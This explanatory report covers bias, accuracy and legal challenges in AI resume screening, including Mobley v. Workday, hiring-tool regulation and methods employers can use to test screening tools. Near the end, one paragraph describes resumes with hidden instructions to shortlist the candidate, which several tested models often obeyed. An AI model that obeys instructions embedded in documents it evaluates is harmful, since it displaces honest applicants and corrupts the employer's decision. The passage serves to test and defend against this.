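Researchers usually look for this kind of bias by changing only the name on a resume. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan did this with three embedding models, which favored names associated with White people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. These models were of an older type that compared texts and had no instructions about how to judge an applicant, but news articles still quote the figures as if they described AI hiring in general.

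Later studies disagree about racial bias. In a 2025 study, An and colleagues had several chat models score about 361,000 invented resumes for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than similar men, but Black men lower than similar White men. At a given threshold, these gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The same year, Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their prompts, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then favored Black over White applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Without those details, simply telling the models not to discriminate had seemed to prevent the bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that racial disparities have changed direction between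 model generations, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Test results also depend on whether the model may decline to choose between two equally qualified people. Capable models mostly decline when they can, as GPT-5 did in Castleman and colleagues' experiment. If the software has to rank the two, a slight preference can decide every close case. An employer therefore can't tell from published studies whether its tool disadvantages Black applicants, White applicants or neither. To find out, it has to run its own test resumes with the names changed, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

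Removing names from resumes wouldn't remove every sign of an applicant's race or health. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from the college an applicant attended. A gap in work history can indicate illness, a claim made in a major lawsuit over AI screening.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software, and all of them rejected him. HR Dive reports that he inferred the rejections were automatic because some came immediately or in the middle of the night. Several other applicants have joined the lawsuit.

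He sued the vendor rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a software company can be liable for hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the argument that Workday could be the employers' agent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024). She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, so the plaintiffs have to show that its tools had an adverse impact.

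Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, Lin rejected its argument that only employees, not applicants, can bring adverse-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. In June, she let people who live outside California pursue claims under that state's law, because Workday designs and runs its tools there. But she dismissed a claim about Workday's own hiring and another about Asian American applicants. She dismissed the second on procedural grounds, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In July, she refused to let the company appeal the age ruling before the case ends.

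The June ruling also allowed a disability claim to proceed from a woman with asthma who has survived cancer. She alleges that the software detected interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery. Filters for gaps in work history are common, so many people could have a similar complaint. Discrimination and error overlap here, because a year of chemotherapy, for example, has no bearing on whether an accountant can do accounts.

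No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) said they had to meet only a "low bar" for this. More than 15,000 have joined. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes as well. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

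Workday's main argument in November shows how hard it is for applicants to prove that AI screened them. The company wrote that there is no evidence its AI features scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Bot Mutiny reports that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs named had switched those features on and nearly 500 had not. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

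If that is right, many of the plaintiffs were wrong about what rejected them, but the features may still have made a difference. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. When employers reject nearly everyone, a list of rejections looks much the same with or without a biased tool. The plaintiffs would need the selection rates, by age and race, of applicants who were scored and applicants who weren't. Workday says the data it handed over doesn't include age. The judge ruled in June that the company may keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday tells the press that it tests its products rigorously,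 but nobody outside the company can check the results.

The case matters more because the US government has stepped back from this kind of claim. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order against adverse-impact enforcement in April 2025, and that a federal memo argued in June 2026 that such enforcement contradicts the main civil rights law on employment. Applicants can still sue. A victory for Mobley would make vendors answerable for unequal results, but it would not help a 30-year-old whom the same software underrated because of an unusual career.

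### An applicant's score as a credit report

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the plaintiffs argue that the vendor must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 because a score compiled about a job applicant is a consumer report, like a credit report or a background check. Their claim doesn't depend on discrimination. In October 2026, Mills listed the case among those still testing the law and mentioned no ruling on this question.

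If the plaintiffs win, applicants would gain rights that people already have when a background check contains an error. An employer that wants to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first give them a copy. The applicant can dispute what it contains, and the agency that compiled it must investigate, usually within 30 days. The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.

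Discrimination law doesn't help the accountant whose resume was parsed with the wrong end date, which created a false three-year gap, unless such mistakes happen more often to a protected group. Under the credit-reporting law, she could see the gap, point to the correct date and have it fixed, though perhaps after somebody else got the job. The nurses whom the insurer's classifier rejected would gain much less from that law. Every fact in their reports may be right, and they would find it difficult to dispute a 2% estimate of their chances as "inaccurate" when it correctly describes whom the insurer hired in the past.

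### Audits, notices and appeals

New York City was the first to regulate these tools directly. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool that largely drives a hiring decision only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

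An audit under this law consists of selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the people the tool selected could do the job, and the employer may keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers, which can hide results for individual jobs. Based on Bommasani and colleagues' results, an audit of all the pymetrics data together would have reported an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and nothing about the 82 jobs.

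Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and many have concluded that it doesn't. If a recruiter makes the final decision, an employer can say that the tool doesn't drive it. The state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

California relies mostly on its existing discrimination law. Since October 2025, state regulations have specified that this law covers automated hiring systems and have required employers to keep the data for four years, which should help future plaintiffs who face Mobley's problem of proof. Rules from the state's privacy agency, due to apply to hiring from January 1, 2027, will require larger businesses to tell applicants about software that replaces human decisions and, in many cases, to let them opt out. An employer can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, or by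 using a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, "works" for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The requirement that the tool work is unusual in this area of law, but the employer first decides whether it does, and an applicant would have difficulty challenging that decision.

Another California bill, which reached the governor in September 2026, would ban employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, but as Mills describes it, the ban wouldn't cover rejecting applicants. Mills also reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing AI as a defense against discrimination claims, which again helps only people with such a claim.

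Colorado came closest to giving rejected applicants a remedy for mistakes. Under the AI law it passed in 2024, an employer that rejected an applicant with the help of a high-risk system would have to state the main reasons, let the applicant correct errors in their personal data and offer an appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. The accountant could have used all of these rights, but she couldn't have sued an employer that ignored her, because only the attorney general could have enforced the law. In 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 under pressure from companies that wanted to rewrite it, and its final requirements may differ from the 2024 text.

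In the European Union and Britain, applicants can ask an employer for a copy of the data it holds on them and have factual mistakes corrected. These rights apply whether or not a computer made the decision alone. They would also help the accountant if she suspected a mistake, but most people who receive a standard rejection have no reason to suspect one.

The EU's AI Act requires employers that use AI hiring tools to have competent people oversee them and to tell applicants that the tools are in use. It also lets a rejected applicant ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, so applicants can't count on them yet.

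The AI Act is also the only one of these laws that requires vendors to report their tools' accuracy. A hiring tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for employers must state that level and how the vendor measured it. The act sets no minimum and doesn't require vendors to report a false rejection rate, and applicants have no right to see the instructions. The vendor of the imaginary tool described at the start could truthfully report 92% accuracy, even though the tool rejected 150 of 500 qualified people.

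## How much should developers' doubts weigh in a decision to use a tool?

An employer that can't get a false rejection rate from a vendor has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how people who work in AI treat hiring software. If researchers at Google DeepMind invite applicants to bypass their own company's system, another employer may wonder whether to buy a similar one.

### Why an insider's doubt might count

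Developers can see failures that outsiders can't. They know which test runs went wrong, they read customers' complaints, and they can check how the tool scored someone they know is good at their job. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because their employer earns money from AI. A salesperson's praise is worth little, since they would praise the tool whether or not it worked, but an engineer who criticizes it at some risk to their career probably has grounds for doing so.

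Vendors' help pages sometimes contain such doubts. Metaview warns users of its Application Review feature that "strong candidates may be underscored". It advises them to use the results to set priorities, not to make decisions, and to look again at candidates near the cutoff. This is a developer's opinion of its own product, and it concerns the error that matters here. But Metaview gives no numbers, and the warning also protects the company if a customer later complains.

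The doubts of Amazon's engineers in Edinburgh should carry a lot of weight, because they built the resume engine and saw its near-random results. The DeepMind team's doubts should carry much less, because even if its members are experts on language models, they probably know no more about Google's hiring software than any other department does. They could be wrong about why an application never arrived, and may even be wrong about what kind of tool the software is, since the former recruiter cited by 凤凰网 described screening questions rather than machine learning.

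The team also had little to lose by giving the warning. It appeared in a document that they didn't want widely shared, and it encouraged people to fill in the form, which was the document's purpose. On the other hand, people writing privately to applicants have less reason to exaggerate for effect than people talking to the press.

The team's jobs are also unusual. A resume shows little about whether somebody cares about the risks of AGI and much more about whether they have run a payroll, so the same filter could be poor at finding safety researchers but adequate for finding payroll clerks.

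### When one missed candidate is expensive

A team may also have good reason to bypass a filter that works well. Reading a rejected application pays when

p × V > c

where p is the probability that the applicant is qualified, V is the value to the employer of finding that person, and c is the cost of reading.

In the earlier example, one in 60 rejected applicants (1.7%) was qualified. If a recruiter costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each application, each application costs $5 to read. The employer then spends $300 for every qualified applicant among those rejected, so reading the rejected applications is worthwhile if finding one qualified applicant is worth more than that.

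The real break-even value is higher because readers make mistakes. The imperfect reader described earlier recognizes six in ten qualified people and wrongly approves 5% of the others. Out of 60 applications, this reader would send an average of 0.6 qualified people and about three unqualified ones to interview. If an interview costs $100, the employer spends about $655 on reading and interviews, or roughly $1,100 per qualified person found.

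V is the gain from having one more qualified candidate, not the value of a good employee. A warehouse with 350 qualified applicants for 100 jobs gains almost nothing from the 351st, so paying even $5 to read another resume is a waste of money. A research team that struggles to fill a position gains far more, and it may gain again if the same candidate suits a later opening. The DeepMind team said in an earlier post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, that it expected to use the applications it received for further hiring that year.

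Suppose an additional suitable candidate is worth $30,000 to such a team. If reading an application costs $5, it pays to read the rejected ones even if only one in 6,000 comes from a suitable person. In the example's pile of 9,000, that would be one or two people, a false rejection rate of about 0.3%. Nearly any employer would call that an excellent filter, but the team would still be right to read the applications it rejected. The case for a form is even stronger, because people who bother to fill it in are probably more suitable than the average rejected applicant.

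### How far a bypass should move an employer

A bypass is therefore somewhat more likely when the filter is bad, but it also happens when the filter is good. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have a bad filter, and teams bypass bad filters half the time and good ones 30% of the time. Then 15 companies with a bad filter and 21 with a good one will have a bypass, so about 42% of the companies with a bypass have a bad filter. An employer that saw a 30% chance that its filter was bad should raise that to 42% after learning of a bypass.

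The same numbers also apply when nobody complains. Of the 64 companies without a bypass, 15 have a bad filter, so the employer should lower its estimate of the chance that its filter is bad to 23%.

How much a developer's action should raise our suspicion of a tool depends on how often teams would act that way if nothing were wrong. Few teams would build a resume engine, test it and give up on it if it worked. If teams abandoned only 5% of good tools and half of bad ones, learning that a tool had been abandoned would raise a 30% suspicion that it was bad to 81%. So Amazon's decision to abandon its engine is much better evidence than the DeepMind form, at least about engines of that kind.

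For a case that employers learn about from the news, even 42% may be too high. Google has many teams, and a reporter needs to find only one. Suppose 300 of them are hiring, and each has a 1% chance of setting up such a form even though the filter is good. The chance that at least one does so is 95%. News of a single form would then raise a 30% suspicion that the filter is bad only to about 31%, even if a bad filter were certain to lead to one. The number of teams with a form would be far more informative. If the filter is good, about three teams should have one, and 30 would be hard to explain. These figures are invented, and an AI research team isn't a random pick from Google's departments, but the single report probably deserves less weight than the 42% suggests.

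Doubts about hiring software are also common. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey of 665 US recruiters and hiring managers, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates, according to IT Brew. If most recruiters already have some doubt, one more person's doubt adds little information. The DeepMind team's doubt concerns Google's system, so an employer choosing another vendor's product should give it even less weight.

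The change in suspicion matters only if it changes what the employer does. Suppose testing a filter costs $2,000 and an undetected bad filter would cost the company $20,000. Testing is then worth the cost whenever the suspicion is above 10%. An employer at 30% should test anyway, so the developers' doubts make no difference. An employer at 8% would move to about 13% on the first set of assumptions, enough to make testing worthwhile. Insiders' doubts therefore matter most to employers that were nearly certain their tool was fine.

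A direct test is far stronger evidence than developers' doubts. Suppose a bad filter rejects 30% of qualified applicants and a good one rejects 5%, and a careful reader checks 300 rejected applications from the earlier example. If five of them are qualified, the employer's suspicion that the filter is bad rises to about 98%. If none are, it falls to about 1%. These results hardly depend on whether the employer's initial suspicion was 30% or 42%.

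### Who gets a side door?

The DeepMind form protects only the applicants who hear about it. Flanagan objects that a private route helps "known, connected candidates" while everyone else has to trust the filter. A document that readers are asked not to share probably reaches friends, former colleagues and people already working in the field before it reaches a physicist who studied AI safety on her own.

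Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 30% of 500 qualified applicants, and 50 of the 500 know about a form that guarantees a human reader. None of those 50 are wrongly rejected by the filter, but 135 of the other 450 are, so the overall false rejection rate falls only from 30% to 27%. The 50 are also the people most likely to have a contact at the company to complain to, so the company may hear less about the filter's mistakes. Flanagan similarly points out that a private form produces no support ticket, and no data on how often the filter is wrong unless the team compares its own choices with the filter's.

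In the team's defense, the form gets an application read but doesn't guarantee a job. The team can also read only so many applications, and those from people who already know its work are more likely to be worth reading. It would be fairer to publish the form and, if too many people use it, read a random selection. Strangers would then have the same chance of being read as friends, though the team would find fewer suitable people per hour. This would probably take too much time for a small team of researchers, but a large company could do it.

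Nobody is likely to build such a form for warehouse jobs, because one more candidate adds almost no value for the employer. If a tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the warehouse hires the next person, who is about as good, and never notices, but the rejected applicant may lose weeks of pay.

If the cost rule included the applicant's loss, reading rejected resumes would be worthwhile more often. If starting a job two weeks sooner were worth $1,200 to the applicant, a $5 reading would be worthwhile if one in 240 rejected applicants were qualified. But this overstates the benefit because the number of jobs is fixed. When a recruiter hires a qualified applicant the tool had rejected, another qualified person may not get the job, so the total loss changes little. If the tool's mistakes are consistent rather than random, the loss falls on the same people at every employer that uses it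 instead of being spread among many.

A lack of complaints from developers is limited evidence that a tool is reliable, because the insiders who speak up are usually those whose own hiring suffers. A software team that misses a rare specialist will notice, but the developer of a warehouse hiring tool may never hear that it rejects good packers.

### What to ask the developer

A vendor's staff won't often volunteer their doubts, but an employer can ask whether the vendor uses the tool on its own applicants and, if so, whether the tool may reject them. Amazon lets its software advance some applicants without a recruiter but leaves the rest to its recruiting team, and an employer may want to copy that limit.

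Workday uses one of its products, HiredScore Spotlight, on its own applicants. Spotlight grades applicants from A to D by how closely their reported qualifications match a job's requirements. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes an analysis that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Secretariat, which is more than most vendors disclose. Workday trusts Spotlight enough to use it, but a company may also use its own software because it is cheap and helps with sales. A buyer should ask what Workday's recruiters do with an application graded D.

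The employer should also ask what errors the developer has measured. Vendors usually answer with a bias audit, because New York City requires one. Two others are available from Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) and Warden AI's *Greenhouse Talent Matching NYC LL 144 Audit Report* (2026). All three compare outcomes between groups:

| Tool | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiredScore Spotlight (Workday) | Workday's applicants for five job profiles in the New York area, September 2025 to February 2026 | Grades, compared by gender and race | No evidence of disparate impact |
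| Matching Model (Eightfold) | More than 29 million assessments, 2024–2025 | Share of each group scoring at or above the median | Lowest impact ratio 0.88 |
| Talent Matching (Warden AI) | 16,214 test cases, July 2026 | Share of each group rated a good or strong match | Lowest impact ratio 0.84 |

Like other tests for adverse impact, these audits don't measure false rejections, and a tool that assigned scores at random would almost certainly pass all three.

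The details weaken the audits further, even as evidence about bias. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the auditor, BABL AI, reviewed them. The gender comparison left out 75 million records, about three-quarters of the total, because the applicant's gender was unknown. Warden AI tested Greenhouse's tool on real resumes from its own collection because there wasn't enough historical data, and it warns that the findings "do not predict outcomes for any specific employer". The tool rated 64% of the cases as only a limited or partial match, although Warden AI had paired each resume with a job in the same occupation. Many of those people may have been unsuitable, but the audit's results would be the same if a third of them were good candidates.

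Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* adds that the tool can't advance or reject anyone automatically and that every new version must pass a bias audit before release. These audits are a good model for accuracy tests, which vendors could run just as often. Eightfold has at least published a measure of accuracy. Anzenberg and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 for its model, but a buyer can't calculate the false rejection rate from this without knowing the threshold and the applicant pool.

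It helps if the employer asks the developer a question that a bias audit can't answer. For example, of the people customers interviewed and wanted to hire, what share did the current version score below the threshold? The employer should then ask which jobs the figure covers, how many people it includes, and whether the interviewers had seen the score. Learning that the developer doesn't know is also useful.

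The UK government's guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, written for buyers without technical training, gives examples of acceptable evidence for a supplier's claims. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary in *Artificial intelligence*, the guidance recommends testing a system's performance during a pilot in the employer's own setting. If the employer lacks the expertise, the supplier should do the testing. In that case, the employer should at least choose the test resumes and not tell the supplier which applicants are good.

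### What to check before a tool may reject anyone

An employer can do most of the testing without the developer's help. The cheapest checks should come first, because a tool that fails one doesn't need further testing. During testing, the tool should score applications without rejecting any, while recruiters work as before.

The employer should start by running the same resumes several times, as Roy and colleagues did. Running 100 real resumes 20 times each would cost about $21 at the price Anzenberg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, though a vendor may charge more. The employer should then count the applicants who pass in some runs and fail in others, and the tool shouldn't reject any of them.

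The next check is to change the wording and layout of the resumes but not the facts, as Chen and Xiao did. An employer with 50 resumes can check by eye that the facts are the same. It should upload real files, including some with two columns, to test the parser as well as the scoring. It should also compare the results with those of the first check. If 6% of outcomes change when the resumes are unchanged and 8% change after rewording, the wording accounts for only about two percentage points.

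A tool that gives every applicant a 50 would pass both of these checks, because its scores never change, but it would be useless. In Chen and Xiao's test, Llama 3.2 3B was slightly more stable than the larger Llama 3.1 8B but much worse at finding the stronger applicant.

The third check therefore uses pairs in which one applicant is known to be better, as Castleman and colleagues did. The employer can take the resumes of good employees, replace the names with invented ones, and remove one required qualification at a time. It should test the qualifications that matter for its own jobs, because models differ in what they detect. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, the models detected the removal of required qualifications between 26% and 87% of the time.

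Testing pairs of resumes is not enough, because a tool can rank every pair correctly and still reject both applicants. The employer also has to run the complete resumes through the tool at the threshold it plans to use, and count the rejections. Some of these resumes should come from people with unusual careers, such as the nurses who could handle insurance claims. If the tool rejects several valued current employees, the employer can decide against it without further testing.

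A resume with a hidden instruction to shortlist the candidate is worth adding to a test of the tool. Without protection, three of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested often obeyed such instructions. Formatting the prompt better reduced the highest compliance rate from about 96% to below 6%, but a method that worked well for two of the models failed for Nemotron-3-Ultra. An applicant who cheats this way can take a place from an honest one if recruiters read only the top of the list.

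Constructed resumes can't show how the tool treats real applicants, so the fourth check is to take a random sample of the applicants it would have rejected. Joshi (2022), a professor at the business school IMD, suggests looking at the LinkedIn profiles of 50 failed candidates to see what they have done since, and adding a few of them to the interview shortlist. Interviewing them is better, because a good job elsewhere may reflect luck or contacts and takes a year or more to show up. A sample of 50 is also too small. In the earlier example, where the tool rejected 30% of qualified applicants, 50 rejected applications would include no qualified person about 43% of the time. Reading a few hundred and interviewing the most promising people would be much more informative.

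Last, before sending any rejections, the employer needs to set up a way for rejected applicants to reach a person. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers to explain that candidates can challenge automated decisions and ask for human review, and to review their systems for bias every month. If 5% of the 9,000 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took five minutes, the work would take less than 40 hours. The rejection message should mention this option so that applicants without connections know about it too.

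Roy and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the original evidence, a defined task and the authority to act. The employer can test whether its reviewers use that authority by slipping in a few good resumes that the tool scored too low. If the reviewers uphold those rejections, the review isn't protecting applicants from the tool's errors.

The employer also needs a record of each rejection. Flanagan wants companies to be able to say which signal the filter gave weight to in rejecting any candidate, and to show that it treated similar candidates alike. This is easy with keyword rules, but a language model's stated reasons may be unreliable. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which an attempted manipulation had reversed a model's decision, and found new errors in the model's justification every time. The employer should therefore also keep the original file, the extracted text, the score,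 the instructions and the version of the tool.

The four checks test only one version of a tool, with one set of instructions and one threshold. Roy and colleagues advise reassessing a system when any of these changes, and Warden AI notes that AI systems often change monthly and sometimes daily. The first three checks need only a fixed set of resumes, so someone can repeat them in an afternoon after each update. The employer should keep that set private, because a vendor that had the resumes could adjust its tool to pass.
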